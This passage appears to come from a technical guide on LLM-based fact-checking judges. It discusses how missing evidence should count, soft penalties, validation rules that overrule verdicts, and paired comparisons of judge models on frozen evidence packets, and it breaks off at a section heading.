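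In this example, the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France is true, and the rival claim that the founder was born in Spain is false. The evidence packet includes the facts that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder. It may or may not include the passage that places Alder in France.

| Passage about Alder | Claim | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the packet | Born in France (true) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
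| In the packet | Born in Spain (false) | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Missing | Born in France (true) | Rejects it | Keeps it as undecided |
| Missing | Born in Spain (false) | Rejects it | Keeps it as undecided |

The two rules give the same result when the evidence is complete. When the relevant passage is missing, the strict rule rejects a true claim and the lenient rule accepts a false one.

Even with the passage, the lenient rule can reject the Spanish claim only because a person has just one birthplace. A rival claim about citizenship would be harder to reject, as the Shakira example showed, because a person can be a citizen of more than one country.

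### Open and closed worlds

In database research, the closed-world assumption treats any statement missing from the records as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database that lists the physicist Marie Curie only as a citizen of Poland. Asked whether she was Australian, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system answers "unknown".

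Both assumptions cause problems if a builder applies them everywhere. The closed-world system would also answer "no" if asked whether Curie was French, although she held French citizenship. The open-world system can never answer "no" from a database that records only positive facts, even when that answer is obvious.

Much of the research on this problem concerns knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as a "born in" link from Curie to Warsaw. Some fact-checking methods score a claim by looking for a path of links between its subject and object. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that people routinely take a missing path as a sign that the claim is false, although an incomplete graph doesn't justify that conclusion.

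### Why no fixed rule gets both cases right

Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that the problem doesn't come from badly designed rules. Their example is the question of when the baseball team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won the World Series.

1. The system finds that Lou Seal is the mascot of the San Francisco Giants, but it finds nothing about the team's titles. A language model proposes 2014.
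2. Two possible worlds fit this evidence. In one, the Giants last won in 2014. In the other, they last won in a different year.
3. The rule's only inputs are the question, the evidence and the proposed answer. These are identical in both worlds, so the rule makes the same decision in both.
4. If the rule keeps 2014, it keeps a false answer in the second world. If it rejects 2014, it loses a true answer in the first.

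Therefore, no such rule can both keep every true answer whose evidence is missing and reject every false answer that lacks support. Choosing at random doesn't help. A rule that keeps the answer with probability *p* errs with probability 1 − *p* in the first world, where the answer is true, and *p* in the second, where it is false, and these add up to 1.

The proof assumes that both worlds are possible, that the evidence doesn't contradict the answer, and that the rule must keep or reject the answer using only the evidence it already has. The result holds however cleverly the rule analyses that evidence. Searching again can help, because a new passage may rule out one of the worlds. A model's memory can help in the same way, unless both worlds are consistent with it too. Abstaining also avoids the forced choice.

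The result doesn't establish how often a rule will err. If nine in ten unsupported answers are false, a strict rule that rejects them all is wrong about one in ten. A builder may accept that error rate, but needs to measure it on the kind of claims the system will check.

### When a gap does justify rejection

The proof does not apply if the records are known to be complete, because a true answer would appear in them. Razniewski and colleagues give as examples a company's database of employees and orders, a university's enrolment records, and the membership of major sports leagues.

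A database is complete for a particular query if it returns everything that a perfect database would. If a database has a complete list of the people Curie advised and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, she didn't advise him. The same database may still lack most of her awards.

Counts can help show whether a database is complete. If a reliable source says that 218 people have won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the database lists 218, a rule can reject any other name. But if Curie received 37 awards and the database lists only two, the absence of a particular award is very weak evidence that she didn't receive it.

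A common shortcut is to assume that if a database has any value for a property, it has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true, and it works well for properties such as birthplace that have only one value. It fails in their example, where the database lists Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A rule that relied on the shortcut would reject the true claim that she won the Chemistry prize.

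Li and Song add that the records must cover the right period and that the lookup must be reliable. When a system searches text, even a complete store doesn't justify a strict rule if the search or a filter can lose the relevant passage before it reaches the judge, as happened with some FEVER claims when Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia.

A strict rule helps when the evidence is complete. If the candidates it removes are all incorrect and account for half of the model's total probability, the probability of the correct answer doubles. Strict rules also suit requirements unrelated to truth, such as the format of an answer.

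### Lowering a candidate's weight

Li and Song's alternative makes an unsupported answer less likely without ruling it out. The model first assigns each candidate a probability, and the system then adjusts it for the evidence:

new probability = prior probability × e^(−λE) / Z

E is the candidate's penalty, which is low when the candidate fits the evidence well. λ sets how much the evidence counts relative to the model's prior probability. Z is the sum of prior probability × e^(−λE) over all the candidates, so that the new probabilities add to 1. A candidate with no support gets a finite penalty, and one that reliable evidence contradicts gets a larger penalty.

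Suppose a model gives 2014 a probability of 0.8 and 2012 a probability of 0.2. The search finds the mascot page and an article from 2013 that names 2012 as the Giants' latest title. The answer 2012 has support, so its penalty is 0. The answer 2014 has none, so its penalty is 2. With λ = 1, the calculation is:

- 2014: 0.8 × e^(−2) = 0.108
- 2012: 0.2 × e^0 = 0.200

Dividing each by their sum, 0.308, gives 2014 a probability of 0.35 and 2012 a probability of 0.65. The wrong answer now ranks higher, but 2014 is still likely enough to justify another search. A strict rule would have deleted 2014 after the first search. If the second search finds a report of the 2014 title, the penalty for 2014 falls to 0. The report also contradicts 2012, so the penalty for 2012 might rise to 5, which would raise the probability of 2014 to over 99%.

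The size of the penalty determines how close the method comes to a strict rule.

| Penalty for having no support | Probability of 2014 after the first search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 3% |
| Infinite | 0% |

The lead passes to 2012 when the penalty exceeds ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. An infinite penalty gives the strict rule.

Li and Song recommend a larger penalty when the evidence is more complete, and Bayes' rule suggests how large it should be. Suppose a search finds support for a share *c* of true claims and never finds any for false ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1 − *c*, which corresponds to a penalty of −ln(1 − *c*) when λ is 1. The penalty is 0.7 if the search finds support for half of true claims, 2.3 for 90%, and 4.6 for 99%, and it is infinite only if the search finds support for all of them.

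The soft method also has drawbacks. A system that must give a single answer will choose the most probable one, so it will reject a candidate at 35% just as if it had been deleted, unless the system searches again or abstains. The penalties are also estimates, and a high λ magnifies their errors. Li and Song prove that if every penalty is off by at most δ, no candidate's probability changes by more than tanh(λδ). When δ is 0.1, that limit is about 10 percentage points if λ is 1 and 46 if λ is 5. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that soft penalties produce more correct answers in practice.

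### Satisfied, violated or unknown

A lenient rule can also work without probabilities. Kitzelmann (2026), in *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA*, checks proposed answers against conditions taken from the question. Each condition is satisfied, violated or unknown, and the rule removes only answers that violate a condition.

Suppose the question is which compounds treat migraine without causing nausea. It contains three kinds of condition.

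| Condition | Satisfied if | Violated if | Unknown if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type: the answer is a compound | The graph labels it a compound | The graph doesn't label it a compound | Never |
| Relation: it treats migraine | The graph has this link | Never | The link is missing |
| Exclusion: it doesn't cause nausea | Never | The graph has a link saying that it does | The link is missing |

The rule removes a gene because it is the wrong type, and it removes a compound with a recorded link to nausea. It keeps a compound with no recorded link to migraine, since the graph may be missing that fact. It also keeps a compound with no recorded link to nausea, but it doesn't count the exclusion as satisfied, because a missing record doesn't show that a drug lacks a side effect.

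Kitzelmann tested the rule on Hetionet, a graph of biomedical facts, with two types of question: which compounds treat a disease, and which compounds treat a disease without causing a certain side effect. Kitzelmann took the correct answers from the graph and mixed in wrong ones, rather than having a language model propose answers. The wrong answers included things of the wrong type and, for the second type of question, compounds with the excluded side effect. In a further test, Kitzelmann randomly deleted 10% of the relevant links from the graph.

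The table gives precision, which here is the share of the listed answers that are correct.

| Question | Before the rule | After the rule | After the rule, 10% of links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the disease | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Treats the disease without the side effect | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Precision rose much more on the second kind of question because the rule could remove compounds with a recorded side effect, while on the first kind it could remove only things of the wrong type. When some of the side-effect records were missing, the rule missed more wrong answers. The size of both gains depends on how many wrong answers of each kind Kitzelmann added, so a real system's gains could be very different.

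Recall, the share of correct answers that the rule kept, was 1.00 throughout because of how the test was designed. Every correct answer started on the list, and the rule used the same graph that defined the correct answers, so no correct answer could violate a condition. Deleting links can't create a violation either.

Kitzelmann didn't test a strict rule, but the study's design allows a rough estimate of how one would perform on the first type of question. If the rule required a recorded "treats" link, deleting 10% of those links would make it reject about 10% of the correct answers. It would accept none of the wrong answers, because none has such a link. Its recall would therefore be about 0.90 and its precision 1.00, compared with 1.00 and 0.70 for the lenient rule. The strict rule's perfect precision is as artificial as the lenient rule's perfect recall, because the "treats" link also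 determined which answers counted as correct.

Kitzelmann also gives each answer a support score, the share of its type and relation conditions that are met. Correct answers averaged 1.00, while wrong answers averaged 0.42 on the first type of question and 0.74 on the second. A developer could use this score to rank the answers that pass the rule instead of deleting the weaker ones. But the test can't show how well this ranking would work, because its setup guaranteed that correct answers would have a perfect score.

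### Errors in the records

Even a rule that rejects only contradicted answers can reject true ones if the records are wrong. If the graph labels a compound as something else, the compound violates the type condition and the rule removes it. A false link between a compound and nausea has the same effect. Kitzelmann assumes that the graph contains no false facts and includes every proposed answer, but acknowledges that the rule could wrongly reject answers if either assumption fails.

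The type condition is stricter than the other two because it has no "unknown" value, so an answer with no type label would count as a violation. This closed-world assumption about types is risky unless the graph's builders labelled everything. A builder with an unreliable graph could add an "unknown" value for missing labels.

The experiment concerns answers drawn from a knowledge graph, not claims checked against text. A program can look up whether a graph contains a link, but a language model has to judge whether a passage contradicts a claim, and it can mistake a passage that doesn't address the claim for one that contradicts it.

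### Telling a judge how to treat silence

With text, a builder can put the lenient rule in the judge's prompt. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-4.1-nano then checked claims from samples of these articles against Wikipedia and selected websites. Its prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with the claim. If the evidence does not address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient", the study's term for "not enough information".

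The prompt includes three examples:

- The claim says that a school was founded in 1920, and the evidence says 1850. The verdict is "refuted".
- The claim is the same, but the evidence says only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes. The verdict is "insufficient".
- The claim says that the Bauhaus influenced the curriculum, and the evidence contains no mention of such an influence. The verdict is "insufficient".

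Distinguishing missing evidence from refutation greatly affects how accurate the articles appear. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecided. A judge that treated missing evidence as refutation could have reported that nearly a third of the claims were false. Saeed and Razniewski didn't run the judge without the instruction, so their results don't show how many verdicts it changed.

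The judge didn't always follow the instruction, so a program searched the explanation for each "refuted" verdict for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict to "insufficient" if it found one. It changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. Such a search can also cancel a valid refutation, for example if the judge explains that the evidence gives 1850 as the founding year and does not mention 1920.

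"Refuted" was also the verdict on which a human annotator agreed with the judge least often. For claims checked against Wikipedia, the reported agreement was 81.8% on "refuted", 87.9% on "supported" and 93.9% on "insufficient", with 33 claims for each verdict. The true figure for "refuted" may be lower, because 81.8% agreement would require the annotator to have labelled at least 27 claims "refuted", but according to the study's totals the annotator gave that label to only 24 of the 99 claims.

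The instruction also rules out some refutations that the evidence justifies. For example, a complete list of winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't include Stephen Hawking, so he didn't win it. But the list contains no positive statement about Hawking, so a judge that followed the prompt literally would answer "insufficient". If the evidence includes complete lists, the builder can identify them in the prompt and allow the judge to treat a missing name as a refutation.

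## Rules that overrule a verdict after it is given

The encyclopedia study used a simple validation rule. A program searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed some "refuted" verdicts to abstentions. Pavlíček and colleagues used four rules that were more elaborate. They also saved the judge's original verdicts, so their records show how many right and wrong verdicts each rule cancelled.

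### What each rule inspects

| Rule | Verdicts it applies to | What it inspects | When it cancels the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | Supported, refuted | The stance and confidence that the judge gave each passage | No passage matches the verdict with confidence of 0.6 or higher |
| Coverage | Supported | The judge's estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covers | The estimate is too low |
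| Conflict declaration | Supported, refuted, conflicting evidence | The stances of all the passages | The passages point both ways and the verdict isn't "conflicting evidence", or the reverse |
| Attribution review | Supported, refuted | The cited passages, which a second model call reads | The passages don't establish who made a statement, what it was and when |

Attribution review runs only if the claim contains a reporting expression such as "said", "wrote", "announced" or "according to". It is meant to stop the judge from confusing a statement with its subject. If the claim is that a mayor said crime had fallen, crime statistics can show that crime fell but not that the mayor said so.

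The other three rules compare fields within the judge's reply, so a program can apply them without calling a model again. They can detect an inconsistent reply but not a misread passage.

All four rules can only change a verdict to "not enough information", so they can correct an error only when that is the reference verdict. If the judge answers "supported" and the reference verdict is "refuted", cancelling the answer replaces one wrong verdict with another. Pavlíček and colleagues call a change harmful if it cancels a correct verdict, beneficial if it produces a correct abstention, and neutral if the verdict was wrong both before and after.

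### How the Labor Day verdict went wrong

The judge entered "supported" in the verdict field for the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions, although its reasoning and its assessment of the passage both pointed to "refuted". Stance alignment found no supporting passage, so the system changed the verdict to an abstention.

The rule prevented the system from telling users that a false claim was true, but it could not use the right answer, which appeared in two places in the reply. The audit counts the change as neutral.

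The same contradiction occurred on four other claims. In all five cases, the verdict field was "supported", but the reasoning and the passage stances were "refuted". Negation may be part of the cause, because two of the claims are negated ("incapable of" and "is not"). In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B, the judge model here, changed its answer only 53% of the time on average when the question was negated. However, the other three claims aren't described as negated, and the judge's reasoning reached the right conclusion every time.

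The order of the fields may matter too. In a later test by Pavlíček and colleagues, some replies began with a verdict and then ran out of space before the judge had finished assessing the evidence. A judge that gives its verdict first could reach a different conclusion while reasoning and leave the old label in place. The study didn't test this explanation, but a builder could do so by asking for the verdict last.

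### What the rules changed on 293 claims

The audit covers one 9B model, which judged each claim after a single search of the small stores of annotated evidence. The rules changed 24 verdicts.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance alignment | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
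| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 220 to 215. All of the loss was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 of 100 to 65. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66 there. Correct verdicts rose from 80 to 81 on FEVER and stayed at 69 on FEVER 2.0.

Of the 24 verdicts the rules cancelled, 14 were wrong (58%), compared with 25% of the judge's answers overall, so the rules did pick out errors to some extent. Conflict declaration cancelled five verdicts, all of them wrong, and stance alignment cancelled nine, six of them wrong. Attribution review did much worse, as only two of the nine verdicts it cancelled on AVeriTeC were wrong. The judge was wrong on 29% of AVeriTeC claims before the rules applied, so cancelling nine verdicts at random would have done about as well.

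The mix of claims also worked against the rules. Only seven of the AVeriTeC claims have a reference verdict of "not enough information", and the judge was already right on three of them. Even perfect rules could have gained only four correct verdicts. The published counts imply these results for each reference verdict:

| Reference verdict on AVeriTeC | Claims | Right before the rules | Right after the rules |
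|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Refuted | 66 | 50 | 42 |
| Not enough information | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Conflicting evidence | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates of the four groups, rose from 51% to 58% even though ordinary accuracy fell by six points. The whole gain comes from three claims, which is too few to rely on. But a builder could report the same rules as an improvement or a failure, depending on the measure.

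The loss on AVeriTeC is also uncertain. Nine right verdicts became wrong and three wrong ones became right, and 12 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. The loss was between six and nine correct verdicts in all 13 versions of the search that used only these four rules. This consistency is weaker evidence than 13 independent tests would be, because all 13 versions checked the same claims and mostly gave the judge the same evidence.

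With the full stores, the rules cancelled 14 correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and corrected one wrong one, which implies that they lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%. Compared with the small stores, the judge's own accuracy was 22 points lower and the final accuracy was 29 points lower. The rules therefore account for seven points of the 29-point drop, which a builder might have attributed entirely to the search.

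The researchers had also used all 293 claims to develop the system. They had written earlier rules after reading its errors on the FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC claims, but they switched those rules off for this study. The results might differ on new claims, and nobody has measured in which direction.

### Why attribution review did most of the harm

Attribution review covered 15 claims and cancelled ten verdicts, seven of which were right. In two of those seven cases, the claim wasn't about a statement.

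One claim was that Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, already had a "declared" coronavirus case by March 11, 2020. The judge refuted it based on a passage saying the county had no confirmed cases on that date. The word "declared" triggered a review, which rejected the refutation. The other claim was that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", and the system mistook the noun "states" for a reporting verb.

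A better trigger would have prevented these two errors. The other five were on claims that the trigger was meant to catch, and they point to a problem with the test itself. A passage that establishes the speaker, the words and the time can prove that a quotation is real, but no such passage exists for an invented quotation. Pavlíček and colleagues found that, in practice, the review accepted only an explicit denial as grounds for refuting an attribution.

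Schlichtkrull and colleagues' guidelines for AVeriTeC, by contrast, let annotators refute a quotation by showing that a record of it should exist but doesn't. Annotators had to search for the quotation and any paraphrase of it, and document that other statements by the same person were easy to find. One claim, for example, was that the Reserve Bank of India had announced a ban on 2,000-rupee notes. The annotator found that the bank publishes all its official announcements on its website, then checked whether this one was there. That reasoning would fail a review that requires an explicit denial.

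The guidelines also allow annotators to refute a claim because it came from a satirical site. In two of the seven harmful cases, the judge had answered "refuted" for that reason and the review cancelled the verdict. In a third case, the judge had relied on the order of events.

All seven correct verdicts that the review cancelled were "refuted". If the review had applied only to "supported" verdicts, it would have avoided all seven errors and still checked whether the evidence proved that somebody said something. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't test this change, and the claim-by-claim list doesn't give the original verdict for the one case where the review helped.

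The trigger could cause even more trouble in live use, because users won't clean up their claims as AVeriTeC's annotators did. The annotators removed phrases such as "says" unless the question was whether the person had really said it. The guidelines give the example of a claim that the Nigerian politician Peter Obi "claimed that" capital expenditure had reached certain figures. The fact-checkers had investigated the figures, so the annotators were to delete the reference to Obi. A system could first ask a model whether the claim is about the statement or its content, and run the review only if it is about the statement.

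### Thirty-three abstentions despite complete evidence

The final verdict was "not enough information" on 34 claims whose reference verdict was "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of them, the packet contained a complete evidence set. The rules imposed 18 of those 33 abstentions, and the judge chose the other 15.

| Cause of the abstention | Source | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
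| Verdict contradicts the judge's own reasoning | Rule | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right verdict, but no passage marked as matching it | Rule | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Attribution review cancels the verdict | Rule | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Conflict declared without passages on both sides | Rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge won't refute or support a claim from a different stated property | Judge | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge doesn't resolve an unusual paraphrase | Judge | 0 | 2 | 0 |
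| Judge doesn't accept the claim's origin as a refutation | Judge | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Judge doesn't take an arithmetic or evaluative step | Judge | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The split between rules and judge comes directly from the saved replies, so it is reliable. The finer causes are exploratory. The language model Claude proposed them after reading the replies and evidence, and no human independently validated them.

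In two of the three cases where the verdict was right but no passage matched it, two passages together supported the claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, as with the Acme claim. In the third case, the judge left out the passage assessments. Improving the search wouldn't have helped with any of these claims. A builder could let several passages with partial support satisfy the rule together, or ask for the missing assessments before cancelling the verdict.

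The rules imposed 18 abstentions. In 15 of these cases, the judge's reply contained the right answer, ten times in the verdict field and five times in the reasoning. In the other three, the judge's original verdict was wrong too.

On the Wikipedia claims, the judge's own abstentions came mostly from not drawing inferences that the annotators had accepted. For example, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not conclude that it wasn't a horror film. Another passage defined benzodiazepines as a class of drugs, but the judge did not rule out a music genre with the same name. These abstentions are defensible, because a film can belong to two genres and FEVER's annotators were supposed to abstain on the similar claim that Shakira is Canadian. The judge also treated "started living" as ambiguous when the evidence gave a date of birth,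 which is harder to defend.

On AVeriTeC, the judge abstained on four claims that began on satirical or fabricated news sites because the evidence contained nothing about the supposed events. In another case, it had two counts but didn't divide them to check a percentage. It also abstained on whether a set of rules was "very strict".

A builder could address some of these cases by listing the permitted inferences in the prompt. AVeriTeC's guidelines, for instance, allow "refuted" when the evidence makes a claim unlikely without disproving it. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest such a prompt but didn't test one. It would probably raise agreement with AVeriTeC's labels, but a medical fact-checker might reasonably prefer the stricter judge.

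### Using the passage assessments to correct a verdict

When the verdict is "supported" but the judge marked every passage it assessed as "refuted", a program can change the verdict to "refuted" instead of making the system abstain. This would have given the reference verdict in all five such cases in the audit, including the Labor Day claim.

Five out of five overstates how well the method would work, because the five cases come from the 33 abstentions, all of which have a reference verdict of "supported" or "refuted". None of them could therefore be a claim on which abstaining was the right response to a contradictory reply. When Pavlíček and colleagues looked at ten judges, the passages gave the right verdict in 19 of the 27 cases where the reply was contradictory.

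*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for letting a program assign the verdict. It checked claims from 300 scientific papers. A language model assessed whether each piece of evidence was sufficient and which side it favoured, and a program turned the assessments into a label. When a language model chose the label instead, using the same assessments and rules, the share of problematic claims labelled "supported" rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of sound claims labelled "supported" rose from 77.6% to 80.9%. The program was therefore more cautious as well as more consistent with the rules.

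The program needs a way to combine passages that handles claims with several parts. Suppose the claim is that Mira founded Acme and was born in Spain. One passage supports the first part and the others refute the second, so the right verdict is "refuted". A program that counted passages might get this wrong. Conflict declaration would cancel the right verdict because it would treat the passages as conflicting. In the audit, it changed only five verdicts and cancelled no right ones, but claims with several parts could easily produce this error. A cautious builder would take the verdict from the passages only when they all agree, and would have the judge assess each part of a longer claim separately.

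Contradictions also reveal only some of a judge's errors. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) measured the share of a judge's reasoning steps that agreed with its verdict. In 59% of the errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict. A rule based on inconsistency can't detect an error when the judge misreads a passage and then reasons consistently from the misreading.

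Qi and colleagues flag doubtful verdicts for human review instead of cancelling them. They choose which verdicts to flag by combining the agreement score with other features of the reply, such as whether its quotations appear in the source. On three kinds of factual check at a recruitment company, reviewing the 18% to 23% of verdicts with the lowest confidence would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors, at the best cut-off. Reviewing a correct verdict that looks doubtful takes some time, but the verdict isn't automatically discarded.

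### Logging and testing each rule

The researchers could do this audit because they had saved the judge's replies. The system abstained on 30 AVeriTeC claims, but the rules had imposed 18 of those abstentions. If the researchers had saved only the final verdicts, the judge would have appeared to abstain too often. A builder might then have replaced the judge or rewritten its prompt, and attribution review would have kept cancelling correct answers.

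For each claim, a builder should save the full reply, the judge's verdict, the result of every rule (not just the first that fails) and the final verdict. Two rules may overrule the same verdict, in which case removing one would change nothing and the builder might wrongly conclude that the removed rule was harmless. The builder should therefore also run each rule alone on the saved replies, which needs no further model calls for stance alignment, coverage and conflict declaration.

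Counting harm and benefit separately can also help identify the cause of a problem. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a checker that has a model rewrite its answer when the checker flags an error. For the two strongest models, all the harm came from flags on physical constants that were already right. The checker was using an outdated convention for one constant, and correcting it removed the harm. Limiting the checker to high-confidence flags had prevented none of the rewrites.

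The audit allows a rough estimate of what two such repairs could achieve here: applying attribution review only to "supported" verdicts, and taking the system's verdict from the passages in the five contradictory cases. If no other rule cancelled the same verdicts, about 226 of the 293 would be right, compared with 215 under the original rules and 220 with no rules. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the same claims to choose the repairs and to measure them. A fair test would settle the new rules first and then run them on claims not used in development.

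That test should include enough claims to trigger every rule. The coverage rule changed no verdicts in this audit, so the results don't show whether it is safe, but it cancelled 15 verdicts from one of the other judges. The test should also count how many cancelled verdicts were wrong, including those where abstaining was also wrong. In the audit, the rules cancelled 14 wrong verdicts and ten right ones. By accuracy alone, this is a net loss of five correct verdicts, but a publisher that would rather say nothing than publish a false verdict might accept that loss.

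## Comparing models, votes and multi-role procedures on the same evidence

A builder who wants better verdicts can change the judge as well as the filter or the rules. The judge could be, for example, a larger model, a majority vote over several readings by the same model, or a procedure that divides the work among model calls with different roles. To compare their accuracy and cost, the builder has to give each one the same evidence packet for the same claim.

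### Why the packets must be identical

If two designs read different passages, a gap in their accuracy could come from the search, the filter or the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues had this problem when they first tested a multi-role procedure called the Tribunal, which could run further searches while the single judge could not. The Tribunal got 47 of 100 claims right and the judge got 50. On a second hundred claims, the Tribunal got 36 right and the judge got 39. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the roles, the extra searching or the small model that filled every role, so they repeated the test with frozen packets of evidence, which they prepared in advance and no design could add to.

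Ties in accuracy can also mislead. In their study of where errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues compared an ordinary dense search with one that also followed links between people, places and things. The two searches led to the same accuracy on each of the three datasets because they returned the same packet for each of the 293 claims. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether following links would help when it changes the packet.

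A builder should therefore keep the evidence packets fixed when testing a judge. For a test of the filter, the builder should change only the filter and keep the candidate pool, the judge and the prompt the same.

### Reading a paired result

The Tribunal study also tested a vote. Pavlíček and colleagues had Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters (9B), judge 300 claims once and then five more times with the passages reordered. The single reading was right on 186 claims and the majority verdict on 196. The vote repaired 17 verdicts and damaged seven, so:

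change in accuracy = (17 − 7) / 300 = 3.3 percentage points

A confidence interval shows how much this figure depends on which claims were in the sample. To calculate it, a program drew 300 claims at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change. It did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from +0.3 to +6.7 points. If a dataset has several variants of one claim, the program should draw them together, because treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

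The exact McNemar test treats the 24 flips as tosses of a fair coin. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of 24 flips, and 536,155 of them contain seven damages or fewer. Doubling that number to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives:

p = 2 × 536,155 / 16,777,216 = 0.064

A fair coin would therefore produce a split this uneven about one time in 16. The interval just excludes zero, but the test's p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Methods often disagree in borderline cases like this one, and the gain is likely but unproven.

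The sample was too small to settle the matter. The study's figures for what it could detect fit a standard approximation:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of claims that flip / number of claims)

A real difference is "detectable" here if the test would find it 80% of the time. With 300 claims, 8% of which flip, the smallest detectable difference is 4.6 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 700 claims at that flip rate, and about 1,900 at the 22% rate seen when the Tribunal replaced the judge entirely.

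### When identical requests get different verdicts

Some verdicts flip even when the input and settings stay the same. Pavlíček and colleagues ran their single-search system twice on the same 293 claims, with the small stores of annotated evidence. The judge received identical requests in both runs, with a fixed random seed and a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness from the output. It still changed 20 verdicts. Seven went from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong label to another, so the number of correct verdicts fell from 215 to 212.

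With the full stores, 32 verdicts changed between two runs. The overall totals were 151 and 152, but accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. Someone who had changed the filter between those runs could easily have blamed that change for the drop.

This nearly happened with two procedures that let the model search again for more evidence. Compared with a single search of the small stores, 22 verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 21 of those cases, the judge had received the same request as before. One procedure seemed to lose 5.4 points on FEVER 2.0, with one wrong verdict corrected and six right ones made wrong, although the extra searching had hardly changed what the judge read.

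The server that ran the model may have caused verdicts on identical requests to change. It reused stored results from earlier requests, and it reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour because different steps used different settings. When the researchers kept one copy loaded throughout, verdicts changed less often. However, they didn't test the server's role directly, and one set of changes remains unexplained.

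Wrong reference verdicts add further uncertainty. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors from four fact-checking datasets. Both models classed 38% of the errors as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. The researchers concluded that label noise alone could explain gaps of less than about five points. The review was small and the two models agreed only moderately, so the five-point figure is rough.

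Before comparing designs, a builder should run the unchanged system at least twice and count the verdicts that flip between runs. If switching to a new design flips about as many verdicts as a repeat run, and the flips go in both directions, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the new design.

### Ten judges on the same packets

Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten judges from eight model families the same frozen packet for each of the 293 claims. The researchers applied three of the four validation rules because they had not yet added attribution review. The table shows the number of correct verdicts before and after the rules were applied. The last column covers the 215 claims with a reference verdict of "supported" or "refuted" and includes abstentions that the rules imposed.

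| Judge | Correct before the rules | Correct after the rules | Abstentions on 215 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, 27B | 228 | 224 | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 217 | 221 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.5, 122B | 222 | 219 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | 220 | 218 | 43 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 220 | 214 | 50 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | 209 | 202 | 44 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30B | 217 | 202 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 203 | 198 | 40 |
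| Phi-4, 14B | 193 | 196 | 60 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 181 | 181 | 82 |

The top four judges are within six correct verdicts of one another, and rerunning a single judge changed its total by three, so their order means little. The order also depends on the dataset. The 122B Qwen model was the best of the three Qwen models on FEVER and the worst on AVeriTeC.

The number of abstentions varied much more, from 17 to 82, or 8% to 38% of the 215 claims. Of the 476 abstentions, 391 came from the judges and the rules imposed the other 85. Larger Qwen models abstained more often than the 9B model. The abstentions also clustered on certain claims, with at least seven of the ten judges abstaining on 26 claims and none abstaining on 76. Nobody traced whether the evidence packets for those 26 claims were complete, so the evidence may have been poor, and some of the abstentions may have been the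 best response to it.

The rules affected judges very differently, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. Before the rules applied, the 9B Qwen model and Muse Glimmer were each right on 217 claims. Afterwards, Qwen was right on 19 more than Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, so the coverage rule cancelled those verdicts. The rules caused the whole difference, but a builder who looked only at final verdicts would have concluded that Muse Glimmer was the worse judge. Anyone who changes the judge should test the rules again.

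### How the Tribunal works

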